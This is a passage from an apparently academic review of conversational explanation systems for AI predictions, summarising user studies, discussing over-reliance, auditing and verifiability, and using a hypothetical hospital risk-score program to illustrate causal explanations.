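One participant reasoned that three features with negative contributions must have low values and therefore needed to increase. But some features, such as the share of available credit an applicant has already used, can lower the score by being too high. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because people need to know details the explanation hides to tell whether a conclusion is valid.

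The interviewees next saw a dashboard with all three explanations, which together contained the information needed to answer every question. This did not reliably correct their mistakes, and they often kept using the explanation they found most intuitive. One interviewee had used the curves to rank the features. When the feature attribution appeared to agree with that ranking, the interviewee took this as confirmation that the curves could be used that way. Wijekoon and colleagues' validation follow-up carries the same risk, because a second explanation may appear to agree with a conclusion that the first did not support.

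Finally, they used an ordinary conversational explainer, which chose a suitable explanation for each question. It made the information easier to find, but some misunderstandings remained. One person read a feature attribution and still believed that the most important features were the ones changed in a counterfactual explanation. The explainer had answered the question without showing why their earlier reasoning was wrong. Nine interviews can't establish how common these mistakes are, but they show that access to the right information may not correct them.

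### How Explanation Navigator responds

Explanation Navigator adds a check before it chooses another explanation. It goes through four steps:

1. It works out what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can support an answer.
3. If not, it tells the user why.
4. It presents an explanation that can answer the question, and why that one is suitable.

Suppose someone looking at a curve asks which feature mattered most. The system replies that the curve can't be used to rank the features, because it varies one and keeps the others fixed. It then shows a feature attribution and leaves the curve on the screen for comparison.

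The developers tell the language model, GPT-5.1, what each explanation method is for, how it works and what it can't establish, so the model doesn't have to work out the limits of each explanation by itself. Separate functions compute the explanations. The design draws on research into correcting misconceptions, which finds that people revise a false belief more successfully when they learn why it is wrong and get a correct alternative.

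Xuan and colleagues tested the system in an online study with 316 participants. Each participant saw either feature attributions or curves and was in one of three groups. The baseline group saw the explanation with a brief note about what it communicated. The scope disclosure group used a chatbot that described why the explanation couldn't answer a question but offered no alternative. The third group used the full Explanation Navigator. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

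Participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants without using the chatbot. The explanation supported an answer to four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Baseline | Scope disclosure | Explanation Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions, feature attributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
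| Unanswerable questions, curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Answerable questions, feature attributions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Explaining the limits improved performance on the unanswerable questions by 21.0 percentage points for feature attributions and 17.9 for curves. Offering a suitable alternative added another 16.0 and 26.3 points, respectively. All four gains were statistically significant. On answerable questions, the full system was 13.4 points more accurate than the baseline for curves, but it was not significantly better than explaining the limits alone for either type of explanation.

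These large effects can't come merely from people choosing "cannot tell" more often, because that would have lowered their accuracy on the answerable questions. The separate scores are safer to use than the paper's overall scores, which don't all match them. For example, with four answerable and six unanswerable questions, the baseline scores for feature attributions average 44.3%, but the paper reports 49.3%.

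Some of the improvement over the baseline may come from the instructions. Everyone knew they would be tested on whether the explanation gave enough information, but only the chatbot groups were told to explore what it could and couldn't provide and given example questions about its limits. The instructions can't explain the full system's advantage over scope disclosure, since both groups got the same ones.

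No group in the online study used a chatbot that offered another explanation without explaining the limits of the first. Xuan and colleagues left out this version because it hadn't reliably worked in the interviews. The study therefore shows that offering another explanation helps when the chatbot also explains the first one's limits, but not how much explaining those limits adds.

Participants in the chatbot groups asked an average of 11.4 and 12.1 questions, little more than the required minimum. An automated analysis classified 77.5% of their questions as going beyond the explanation on the screen. These participants had instructions to look for limits, so people asking freely might ask such questions less often. A manual check of 100 questions found that Explanation Navigator had chosen the right function for 83, so users sometimes got an unsuitable explanation.

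The hospital program could use the same method. Suppose it has reported to the nurse that the dose accounts for 8 of the patient's extra points. She might subtract 8 from 76 and conclude that no change in dose could bring the score below 60. The program should explain that the 8 points come from a comparison with a dose of 40, and that a dose below 40 would reduce the score by more. It could then set the dose to 25 in its model and report a score of 56, which would not trigger the alarm.

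### Free, suggested and fixed questions

When people can either type a question or choose a suggestion, they use both. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 61 people using a language-model assistant for a loan task sent 1,946 queries. They chose about 40% of these from five suggested questions. In other queries, they asked for the assistant's opinion, such as whether it thought an application was creditworthy. A developer who offered only a fixed list would not learn that users wanted to ask this.

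With a fixed list of questions, the developer can make sure that each one has a computed answer, but a participant in the beer classifier study by Stepin and colleagues wanted to ask about accuracy and could not. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) tested a fixed list against a static explanation with no dialogue, so it did not compare different ways of guiding a dialogue.

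The number of questions people ask is a poor measure of whether guidance works. People using *SimXAI* completed their tasks in fewer turns and more accurately than people using TalkToModel's original parser. Someone may stop asking because the answers were good, because the suggestions ran out, or because they don't realise anything is missing. To tell these reasons apart, researchers would have to vary the suggestions while keeping the model and its answers the same, then test what people believe about the causes.

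Whoever ranks the suggestions strongly influences those beliefs. If the hospital program ranked causes by how easily staff could change them, the nurse would see a question about the dose first. That would help her decide what to do, but she might never ask about kidney function, and so never discover the faulty equation she challenged in the earlier conversation, which simply subtracts age from 130.

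The ranking can also serve the interests of someone other than the user. A hospital worried about complaints over prescribing could put questions about the dose last, and a company selling the program could do the same with questions about the program's weakest equation. Neither would have to make the program give a false answer. A nurse in a hurry will probably click the first suggestion, so the ranking could keep her from asking those questions even if she were free to type her own.

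The program could make omissions easier to notice by stating what its answer leaves out. If it gave the drug level as the main reason for the higher score, it could add that one other cause accounts for 4 of the 20 points, with a button to show that cause. It could also let her list every direct cause, including those without a suggested question. She would then no longer depend on the builder's choice of questions to see a cause, though the builder would still decide which causes were in the model.

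## Do people understand the system better after such a conversation?

Suppose the nurse has questioned the hospital program until she ran out of questions, and every reply was accurate. Studies often merge four ways in which this could have helped her:

- satisfaction: she liked the conversation and found the replies useful
- felt understanding: she believes that she understands the program
- measured understanding: she does well on a test, such as a simulation task, in which people predict the system's output for cases whose answers they haven't seen
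- quality of decisions: she makes better choices about patients

One of these can improve without the others. Suppose a blood test puts the eighty-year-old's kidney function at 95. The program doesn't have the result, so it still uses 50 and sounds the alarm. With 95, the score would be 58 and the alarm would not sound. A nurse who understands the program will correctly predict the alarm, but to make a good decision she must also notice that the program is using the wrong figure for this patient.

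Researchers have mostly measured users' satisfaction and how well they feel they understand the system, which require only a questionnaire. Mindlin and colleagues reviewed 15 dialogue systems and found only one that researchers had evaluated with an objective task. In that study, people played a treasure hunt game with a robot that could explain its decisions. The explanations did not significantly improve performance, and fewer than a third of participants felt the need to ask for an explanation.

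A broader review, *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (2023), covers 48 user studies of interactive explanations, including dialogue. Interaction made explanations seem more useful and improved the joint performance of people and AI, but people took longer. Findings on mental effort and overconfidence conflicted. The review lists learning as an underexplored area, so the better joint performance may mean only that people used the explanations well while they could see them.

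### Clicking questions or reading a report

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* directly tested what users learned. The researchers recruited 200 lay users online and had them learn how a classifier uses attributes such as age, occupation and investment results to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

One group clicked on questions and read the answers in a chat window. The other group got a report that contained all the answers at once, in the same order as the list of questions. Nobody typed, so the program could not misread a question. The experiment had three phases:

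1. In the initial test, participants predicted the incomes of ten people from their own general knowledge.
2. In the learning phase, they saw ten altered versions of those people. For each, they made a prediction, then saw the classifier's prediction and the explanations. They then predicted the result for another, slightly different version.
3. In the final test, they predicted how the classifier would label the original ten people, without any explanations.

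The researchers included the initial test because some people can guess incomes well without learning anything about the classifier. The groups did not differ significantly on that test (p = 0.39), but the group that clicked questions did significantly better on the final test (p = 0.004, though the paper's introduction and conclusion give p < 0.004).

The paper shows the groups' scores only as box plots, without means, but one can calculate the size of the difference from the test statistic. If each of the 53 people who clicked questions were paired with each of the 54 who read the report, the person who clicked would have the higher score in about 65% of pairs, counting ties as half. If the format made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. In the initial test, the split was about 52 to 48. Clicking therefore had a moderate advantage, though many people who read the report outscored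 people who clicked.

The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood or how confident they were, so the benefit would not have shown up in a questionnaire. They also did not differ significantly in the predictions they made right after each explanation. Perhaps choosing questions helped people remember what they had learned more than it helped them understand it at the time, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate these effects.

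The study's main weakness is that the analysis includes only 107 of the 200 participants. The researchers excluded people who didn't finish, failed attention checks or rushed. They also added a meaningless attribute called "Work Life Balance", which the explanations always ranked as least important, and excluded anyone who used it to justify a choice in the final test. Some of those people were probably inattentive, but others may have paid attention and misunderstood the explanations. Excluding them could bias the comparison if one format produced more such misunderstandings than the other. The paper doesn't give the number of people excluded from each group.

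### What the best and worst learners asked

The group with the chat window could ask seven types of question. Three were about how much each attribute mattered. The others were about which changes would reverse the prediction, which conditions would keep it the same, what would happen if one attribute changed, and how an attribute's values were distributed in the data.

The researchers compared the 15 people with the highest final scores with the 15 who had the lowest. The high scorers asked what would happen if one attribute changed far more often than the low scorers did. They typically began by asking which attributes mattered most and then explored individual ones. The low scorers more often started with a single attribute and asked shorter sequences of questions. Across all participants, people who asked more questions about individual attributes tended to score higher (r = 0.51).

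Both the best and the worst learners rated the question about changing one attribute as the least useful, although it was the question most closely associated with learning. A developer who chose questions by popularity might have removed it.

These patterns are weaker evidence than the comparison between the formats, because participants chose their own questions. Keen or quick participants may both explore more and learn more. The paper also describes the groups of 15 as the top and bottom 15%, but 15% of 53 people is only about 8. An earlier version of *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* reports almost the same difference between the formats but no significant correlation between questions and final scores.

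Asking what would happen if one attribute changed and the others stayed the same reveals only that attribute's direct effect. A nurse who asked this about age would miss its larger effect through the kidneys.

### Chat against good written help

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for a larger study and reports preliminary results from 42 people. Participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, using features such as temperature, wind speed and time of day. They could see a model's prediction and plots of how each feature contributed to it. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made visible mistakes, such as predicting higher demand in strong winds.

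One group could question a language-model assistant that had access to the prediction model, while the other had written questions and answers about interpreting the plots. During a learning phase, everyone made 16 predictions and saw the true number of rentals after each. The researchers then took away both kinds of help and tested participants on new cases, on how the model worked, and on where it made its largest errors.

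| | Chat | Written answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in bikes | 100.73 | 97.87 | 120.56 for the model alone |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% correct | 47% correct | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about where it goes wrong | 34% correct | 31% correct | 17% by guessing |

None of the differences between the groups was significant. Both groups predicted rentals better than the model, but this doesn't show that the explanations helped, because participants knew something about cycling and wind and had just seen 16 true results. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that people may have learned rules for the task without understanding the model.

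They also write that they don't expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially. This seems too confident for a study with about 21 people in each group. If chat had the same advantage here as clicking questions had in the income experiment, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about 40% of the time. The result is good evidence against a very large advantage for chat, but it does not contradict the income experiment.

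Participants made only modest use of the assistance, so the full study is meant to increase engagement. It will also include a model whose workings participants can't see and a group with no assistance. Without that group, nobody can tell whether the chat and the written answers both helped or neither did.

### Agreeing with the AI when it is wrong

The loan experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* measured participants' decisions. Each of the 306 participants judged ten loan applicants, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group got only the advice, another also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, and three groups could get the same five kinds through a chat.

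In the basic chat, participants chose questions with buttons and menus. A steered version drew their attention to the three features they had used in their own first decision. The last version used a language model and let them type their questions.

| | No explanations | Dashboard | Basic chat | Steered chat | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
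| Switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time, in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether or not it was right. All four groups that received explanations abandoned their own correct answers significantly more often than the group that received none. The language-model group also did so significantly more often than the dashboard group. The gains from following the AI when it was right and the losses from following it when it was wrong largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Every group did worse on average than the AI alone.

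The figures for keeping a correct answer are less precise than they look, because the AI was right about seven of the ten applicants, which left each participant at most three cases in which only they were right. The difference between having explanations and having none is still convincing because it is large and appears in all four groups. The language-model group was a follow-up outside the preregistered plan, so its result needs to be replicated.

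The researchers found no significant difference between the dashboard and the two button-based chats in how well people felt they understood the system. On the study's objective measure of understanding, the language-model group did significantly worse than the dashboard group and both button-based chat groups. These results don't support the abstract's claim that people understood the system better with the chat than with the dashboard.

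That objective measure partly reflects whether people reason like the AI. After each decision, participants named the three features that had most influenced them, and the researchers compared these with the features that SHAP ranked as most important to the AI. A participant who understood the AI perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score, so the language-model group's low score doesn't necessarily mean that they understood the AI less.

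The researchers suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works better than they do. This fits the data, because participants who reported more understanding and trust also tended to over-rely on the AI. But the researchers didn't test the illusion directly, for instance by asking people to explain how the AI worked and then rate their understanding again. Some participants may have switched only because a detailed reply made the AI seem competent.

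### Finding an answer

In the study of a heart disease classifier in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, each participant used both a chat assistant and a dashboard. The researchers recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other dishonest participation. The results come from the remaining five, three of whom also gave interviews.

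The clearest difference came from a question about which feature had contributed most to a particular patient's prediction. With the chat, four of the five named the right feature. With the dashboard, all five named the feature that mattered most across all patients. The dashboard showed the patient's feature ranking close to the overall ranking, while the chat gave only the patient's.

The chat also led one participant to misidentify the model that made the predictions. When the researchers asked what kind of model it was, the participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the conversation, but a decision tree had made every prediction. Someone with this misunderstanding might judge the predictions by how well the assistant writes.

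The median participant rated the chat two points higher than the dashboard on a five-point scale for ease of use, clarity and sense of understanding. The chat and dashboard received about equal ratings for trust and likely future use. All three interviewees wanted a tool that combined the two. One suggested putting the chat inside the dashboard, and another putting parts of the dashboard inside the chat.

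Participants answered the factual questions with the interface open, so the study measured whether they could find information. The user studies of TalkToModel and SimXAI measured the same thing. Finding the right answer is useful to a nurse with a patient waiting, but it doesn't show that she could predict the next patient's score without asking the system. The income and bike experiments come closer to measuring that ability, because participants took the final tests without help.

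### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People analysed | Time taken | Explanations in the comparison group | Help available during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 107 lay users | Median of 26 minutes | The same, in a report | No |
| Bike rentals | 42 people whose work involved decisions | Average of 74 minutes | The same plots, with written help | No |
| Loans | 306 people, most without a background in machine learning | Averages of 22 to 62 minutes | The same five kinds in a dashboard, or none | Yes |
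| Heart disease | 5 people with healthcare backgrounds | Not reported | The same, in a dashboard | Yes |

The choice of task affects how much people can learn. Before the income experiment, the researchers ran a pilot in which 80 computer science students learned about a diabetes classifier. Some students had to look up medical terms or guess. They also struggled to remember numerical thresholds, which changed from patient to patient. The researchers then switched to incomes, where most attributes are everyday categories, and made the practice cases more alike. The changes were sensible, but the benefit therefore appeared in a task chosen to be easy to learn. The hospital program has mostly numerical variables, so a nurse might remember less.

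Expertise may reduce the advantage of chat. In the heart disease study, the participant with the most clinical experience gave the chat and the dashboard the same ratings, while others found the chat easier. One person is too few to establish a pattern, but experienced users may already be able to find what they need in a dashboard.

Spending longer doesn't guarantee better results. In the loan experiment, the language-model group took nearly twice as long as the dashboard group and relied less appropriately on the AI. In the income experiment, time could explain part of the benefit, because people who clicked questions may have spent longer on the explanations than people who read the report. The paper gives only the median time for all participants, so it doesn't show whether they did.

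How much a conversation appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. In the income experiment, the comparison group had the same information but received it all at once, ten times. A chat can more easily outperform a long report if people skim the report. The written answers in the bike experiment were a stronger alternative because the researchers based them on common questions from a pretest and on the topics the assistant was designed to cover. A conversation can add less when a static page already answers the likely questions.

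People do best on tests of what the conversation taught them. Explanation Navigator's chatbot taught people what an explanation can't establish, and they made large gains on questions about this. Participants in the loan experiment never practised recognising when the AI was wrong, so their greater reliance on it is less surprising.

### Testing the second "why?"

None of these four experiments let participants ask why an input had its value. The loan experiment came closest, since participants could ask which sequence of steps led to the AI's prediction and see a path through a decision tree. That path lists the tests an applicant passed or failed, not what caused the applicant's income or credit history. One of the 15 systems that Mindlin and colleagues reviewed lets users go deeper into each part of a classification until they reach basic facts, but the review doesn't describe a user evaluation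 of it.

No published experiment seems to give everyone the same causal model and vary only whether they can follow it step by step. Whyline users could ask "why?" repeatedly and found bugs faster, but the people without it had no equivalent explanations. The StarCraft players saw short causal chains and predicted the agent's actions better, but they couldn't question the links.

Such an experiment would need at least four groups. The program should take every reply directly from the equations, so that mistakes by a language model don't affect the results.

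| Group | What participants receive |
|---|---|
| Step by step | The direct causes of the outcome, then the causes of any value they ask about |
| Matched sequence | The replies that one person in the step-by-step group saw, in the same order and for the same time, with no choice of questions |
| Full report | Every reply on one page |
| First answer only | The direct causes of the outcome, with no further questions |

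If the step-by-step group did better than the group given only the first answer, this would show that people benefit from information further back in the chain. Comparing the step-by-step group with the group given the full report would test whether people learn that information better from a conversation than from a page. Comparing it with the group given the matched sequence would show whether choosing the questions helps, because both groups would see the same replies for the same length of time.

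An ordinary simulation task might miss the benefit. Participants who see a new patient's age, dose and kidney function could predict the risk score perfectly with a formula for those three inputs, without knowing that age affects the kidneys. The test therefore has to include questions that people can answer only if they know how the inputs affect each other.

For example, the researchers could ask what score the program would give a seventy-year-old on a dose of 50. The correct answer is 70. Someone who had learned only that each year of age adds 0.2 points would start from the eighty-year-old's 76 and answer 74. The researchers could then ask what score the eighty-year-old would get if somebody set their kidney function to 60, the value the program gives a seventy-year-old. The correct answer is 72, because the patient would still be 80. A participant who answered 70 to both questions would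 have confused observing a value with setting it.

Participants should take this test after closing the program, and rate their understanding before and after the test. They should also make decisions about some patients for whom one of the equations is wrong. If the explanation helped them understand the program without making them trust it too much, they would overrule it for those patients and follow it for the others.

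The experiment would also have to be large. The income experiment had about 53 people in each group, which gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of the size it found. Choosing the next "why?" may have a smaller effect when the other group sees exactly the same replies. For the same chance of detecting an effect half as large, the researchers would need about 210 people in each group, or 840 in total, after any exclusions.

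## What can a user verify, and what must be taken on trust?

To overrule the hospital program where one of its equations is wrong, a nurse needs some way to notice the error. Suppose the program replies that the drug level is 15 because the dose is 50 and kidney function is 50. That reply contains three claims, and any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

| Claim | What she can do in the dialogue | What she needs from outside |
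|---|---|---|
| The words match the causal model | Ask for the equation and redo the arithmetic | Nothing, if the program displays its actual equations |
| The causal model matches how the system computes | Change a value and see whether the alarm responds as the model predicts, if her question runs the alarm program itself | The code, or a test by someone who can run the alarm without the dialogue |
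| The causal model matches the world | Find out what the model implies about things she can measure | Blood tests, patient records, experiments |

She can check the reply's wording against the displayed equation herself. If a language model has added dehydration to the reply, the equation will show that the drug level doesn't depend on it.

Although the hospital program has an explicit causal model, the user has only the builder's word that the alarm computes with the same equations the dialogue uses to explain it. If an update changed the alarm but not the dialogue, every reply would still match the dialogue's model but would describe how the alarm used to work. A reconstructed model always needs testing to see whether it matches the system's computation, and researchers have developed special tests for neural networks.

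The claim about the world matters most for the patient, and the dialogue is least useful for verifying it. The program computed the kidney function of 50 from the patient's age, and nobody has examined the patient's kidneys, so the nurse can't confirm the value by asking the program more questions.

### Four checks

| Check | In the hospital program | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
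| Add up the contributions | The drug level's 16 points and age's 4 should make the 20-point difference | The listed causes account for the whole difference | The reply omits or miscounts a cause, or the causes interact |
| Ask the same thing by another route | Age accounts for 12 points along the chain, so setting the age to 60 should lower the score by 12 | The two replies are consistent | At least one reply doesn't come from the model, or the causes interact |
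| Predict an intervention before seeing the result | She works out a score of 68 for a kidney function of 70, then asks | She has read the equations correctly, and the program uses them to answer | She misread them, or the program uses others |
| Open the data behind a link | She looks at the records behind K = 130 − A | The link fits those patients | The link lacks support, or the data come from a different kind of patient |

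Adding up the points is a quick check, but it doesn't catch invented causes. If a reply invented dehydration as a cause and split kidney function's 8 points into 5 for the kidneys and 3 for dehydration, the total would still be right. The user also has to avoid adding both a cause and an earlier cause that acts through it, because that would count some points twice.

*Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) proposes a version of the second check for explanations from human experts or language models. It suggests asking the expert or model about parts of the causal pathway they gave, then comparing the answers with the whole pathway. In its example, language models described how an imaginary person in the United States became homeless. A low score can reveal that the pathway needs another direct link, or that the description of one event leaves out something the next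 event depends on. The paper warns that a high score doesn't establish that the causal graph is true, because someone with a coherent but mistaken theory would also score well.

The third check depends on the nurse writing down her own figure before she sees the reply, so that the reply can prove her wrong. Once she has seen a score of 68, she can probably think of a reason why it makes sense, and she could have done the same for 72.

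Only the last check uses anything from outside the model, and experiments with language models suggest that evidence and explanations affect people differently. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether an AI system's answers were true. Retrieved passages and explanations by a language model both made checking more efficient without reducing accuracy. But compared with people who had only the source document, those given explanations relied on the AI more, and those given passages relied on it less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, summarises a large experiment with a similar result. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones.

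*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying less on the AI, while those who used the explanations tended to report relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may open the evidence more often. Together, the three sources reasonably support putting a link to the records beside each equation, but they don't show that a nurse would read the records well.

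Layout can help users find faults that are visible in the steps themselves. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people found the exact faulty step in a language model's reasoning 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph, compared with 66.1% when they read the reasoning as ordinary text. These were logical faults, which a careful reader can find by following the steps. Following the steps may not reveal that the equation for kidney function is wrong, because the steps that use it can still be flawless.

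### When the builder might be misleading the user

The checks so far assume an honest builder who may have made mistakes. A loan applicant may have more reason to be suspicious, because the lender supplies both the decision and the explanation.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) considers an auditor, or a group of users, who can collect many decisions with their explanations and look for contradictions. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on how many decisions they need. With many input variables, the number can be so large that users have no practical way to tell that the explanations are completely made up. The number also depends heavily on how local the explanations are, meaning how small a range of similar cases each one covers.

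An explicit causal model is easier to disprove than an explanation that covers only applicants almost identical to the current one. The equation K = 130 − A covers every patient, so a single case in which the program computes something else would show that the equation misdescribes the program. The narrower explanation can be contradicted only by another almost identical applicant, who may never apply.

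The results in *XAudit* (2022) seem more encouraging. In its experiments, explanations considerably reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed, although the worst cases still took many. The two results don't conflict, because *XAudit* leaves approximate and incorrect explanations to future work. Explanations speed up an audit if the auditor can trust them, but a suspicious applicant is still trying to find out whether they can be trusted.

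### A rival model with the same outputs

Honesty and unlimited questions would still not settle whether the model is true of patients. Suppose another company sells a program with the same equations except the one for the drug level:

L = 0.2D + 0.1A − 3

This rival still computes kidney function as 130 − A, but no other variable depends on it. Substituting 130 − A for K in the original equation, L = 0.2D − 0.1K + 10, gives the rival's equation. The two programs therefore produce the same drug level, risk score and alarm for every age and dose.

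| Question | Original program | Rival program |
|---|---|---|
| What is the patient's risk score? | 76 | 76 |
| Why is the drug level 15 rather than 11? | The dose added 2 and kidney function added 2 | The dose added 2 and age added 2 |
| How much of the 20-point difference comes from age in total? | 12 points | 12 points |
| What would the score be at a dose of 40? | 68 | 68 |
| What would it be at an age of 60? | 64 | 64 |
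| What would it be with a kidney function of 70? | 68 | 76 |

Both programs pass the first three checks. Their contributions add up, different ways of reaching the same quantity agree, and a nurse who has read the equations can predict every result. If she used only one program, she would find no sign in the conversation that the other was possible.

Even interventions on age and dose don't distinguish the original program from its rival. Only setting kidney function directly does, because that breaks its tie to age. A doctor considering treating the patient's kidneys would expect the score to fall by 8 points under the original program but not to change under the rival.

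If the nurse sets kidney function to 70 in the dialogue, the answer shows her what the dialogue's causal model implies. If a technician instead sets it to 70 inside the running alarm program, the new score shows which equation the alarm uses. To find out which equation is true, somebody would have to change actual patients' kidney function and measure the drug in their blood.

Nobody can set a patient's kidney function to a chosen value, but a treatment that improves it comes close, as long as the treatment doesn't affect the drug in some other way. Records are easier to use, but they can't distinguish the two equations if the hospital calculated kidney function from age, because every patient would then fit both equally well. Measured values are more helpful. Suppose two eighty-year-olds take a dose of 50, and tests put their kidney function at 50 and 70. The original equation predicts drug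 levels of 15 and 13, and the rival predicts 15 for both.

If many such pairs differed by about 2, that would count against the rival program. The original would still not be certain, since patients with better kidneys might also take fewer other medicines that raise the drug's level. But the nurse would have a reason to prefer the original that she couldn't have got by asking either program why.

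### Does an explanation need the true causal model?

The rival illustrates the main argument of Karimi's position paper, that the correct explanation is whatever the causal model governing the relevant system implies. Many researchers who develop explanation methods believe instead that there is no correct explanation to compare against, and say this is why they disagree about how to measure their methods.

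He also warns that observation alone often can't identify the model, because several causal graphs can fit the same data, as with the machine fault and the warning light. He wrongly includes the case where two variables both cause a third among the structures that produce similar associations between the two. In that case the two are unrelated unless someone selects the data according to the third variable, just as the fault and the storm are unrelated before the warning sounds. His argument still holds because the other structures support it.

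Since the true model is usually unavailable, Karimi recommends approximate ones. Developers would start from relationships they already know, and users would refine the model through feedback and counterfactual questions. He also accepts that feature attributions may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns or biases.

His best reason for preferring even a partial causal model is that a change in circumstances typically alters only one mechanism. Suppose a new treatment raises every patient's kidney function by 20. If the original equations are true of patients, the builder has to correct only the equation for kidney function, and the model then gives the eighty-year-old the correct score of 68. The same correction to the rival would leave the score at 76, because the rival was accurate only while kidney function followed age in the old way.

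This benefit depends on having the right arrows, and users may not supply them when they refine the model. For example, a nurse might believe that old age itself makes the drug build up and that the kidneys have little to do with it. When the program invites her to correct its model, she removes the link from kidney function to drug level and adds one from age, and the builder refits the numbers. The result is the rival model, which gives every patient in the records the same score as before, so she sees no sign of a mistake. When she next asks why the drug level is high, the program repeats her own belief as the explanation.

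Karimi doesn't address this risk. He does consider the objection that structural causal models may not suit the way people think, because people reason about objects and forces, or about what a reasonable person would have done. Confirming existing beliefs seems the more serious problem for his proposal, since it could happen even with people who find such models natural.

His proposal includes interventions as well as feedback, and real interventions would expose any mistake the nurse has made. Asking the program counterfactual questions would not, because it would answer them from the edited model. A developer could reduce the danger by keeping both versions of the model after an edit and searching for a case where their predictions differ. The program would then report to the nurse that her edit changes no score on record but does change the predicted drug level for patients whose kidneys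 are unusual for their age, and she could order a blood test for one of them. Users' expertise is still worth having, because they may know of causes that no data set contains, but it has to enter the model as a hypothesis.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that, for someone making a single decision, whether an explanation is true matters less than whether it lets them check the AI's recommendation.

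Researchers had hoped that a person with an AI's advice and explanation would decide better than either the person or the AI alone, which the field calls complementary performance. Experiments rarely showed this, and Fok and Weld tried to make sense of the results by listing 29 decision tasks from published studies. In 24 of the tasks, they judge that the explanations did not let people verify the answer, and in none of those did the explanations clearly lead to complementary performance. In the other five, people could verify the answer, and they achieved complementary performance in all five.

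The clearest example is a maze. An AI system claims that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and draws it. Finding a path may take a long time, but anyone can follow the drawn line and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the claim but not refute it, because another path may exist even if the drawn line crosses a wall. The evidence a person needs also depends on the question. If the system claims that one of three exits is the nearest, the person would need to see the shortest path to each exit, not just a path to that one.

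Most explanations in these studies described how the AI reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words that affected it. Fok and Weld argue that such explanations seldom expose mistakes because an AI can reach a wrong answer for a reason that sounds sensible, or a right answer for a bad reason. They add that people tend to accept explanations that fit what they already think and explain away those that don't. Fok and Weld see interactive explanations as a promising way to make answers easier to verify, but warn that they take more effort and can strengthen these biases.

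The pattern in their table is striking, but perhaps too neat. The results were already available when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and the five successful tasks are of particular kinds, such as mazes and factual questions. A fair test would have other people classify the explanations before new experiments.

The argument still gives a good reason to question a causal chain one step at a time. A nurse can't measure a risk score of 76, but asking "why?" once leads her to the drug level that accounts for most of it, which a laboratory can measure. As with the maze, the check can disprove the reply but can't fully confirm it. A measured level of 15 would match the reply without establishing that each unit adds 4 points of risk. If the level were 13, the reply would be wrong, but she still shouldn't dismiss the alarm, because it would also sound at the corrected score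 of 68.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reply that verifiability is too narrow a standard. They value an explanation by how much the information in it improves decisions. They prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the inputs and the prediction, and knows how they relate to the truth, gains nothing from an explanation, because the program computes it from those two things. For instance, the hospital program's reply about kidney function adds no information about this patient beyond what their age already provides.

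Explanations can help only because people may fail to use the information in front of them. For example, an explanation might direct a doctor's attention to something in an X-ray without revealing whether the patient is ill. In Guo and colleagues' terms, an explanation's verifiability matches its usefulness only to the extent that the explanation directly reveals the truth about the case. Information that reveals little by itself, such as a warning that the AI is often wrong, can be more useful if it leads people to rely on their own knowledge.

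Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies that also appear in Fok and Weld's table. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI improved their accuracy by 10 percentage points, although the highlights don't let anyone verify that a review is fake. Highlighting random words improved it by 7 points, with overlapping margins of error, so much of the benefit may not have come from what the explanations contained. In the other study, on whether product reviews were positive, the effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Their analysis indicates that those explanations offered people little they hadn't already worked out.

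The two sides are partly answering different questions. Guo and colleagues measure whether people do better with an explanation than without one, which can happen just because they follow an AI that is more accurate than they are. Fok and Weld also want people to do better than the AI, and they count the hotel study as a failure. The reply by Guo and colleagues implies that an explanation can help the nurse without verifying anything, for example if a chain prompts her to remember this morning's kidney test.

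In a later study, *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested verification directly by having 19 students judge whether a language model's answers to maths problems were correct. Each student judged eight answers without the model's reasoning and eight with it. They were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. The difference is about four judgements out of roughly 150 in each condition, so it isn't evidence that the reasoning did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

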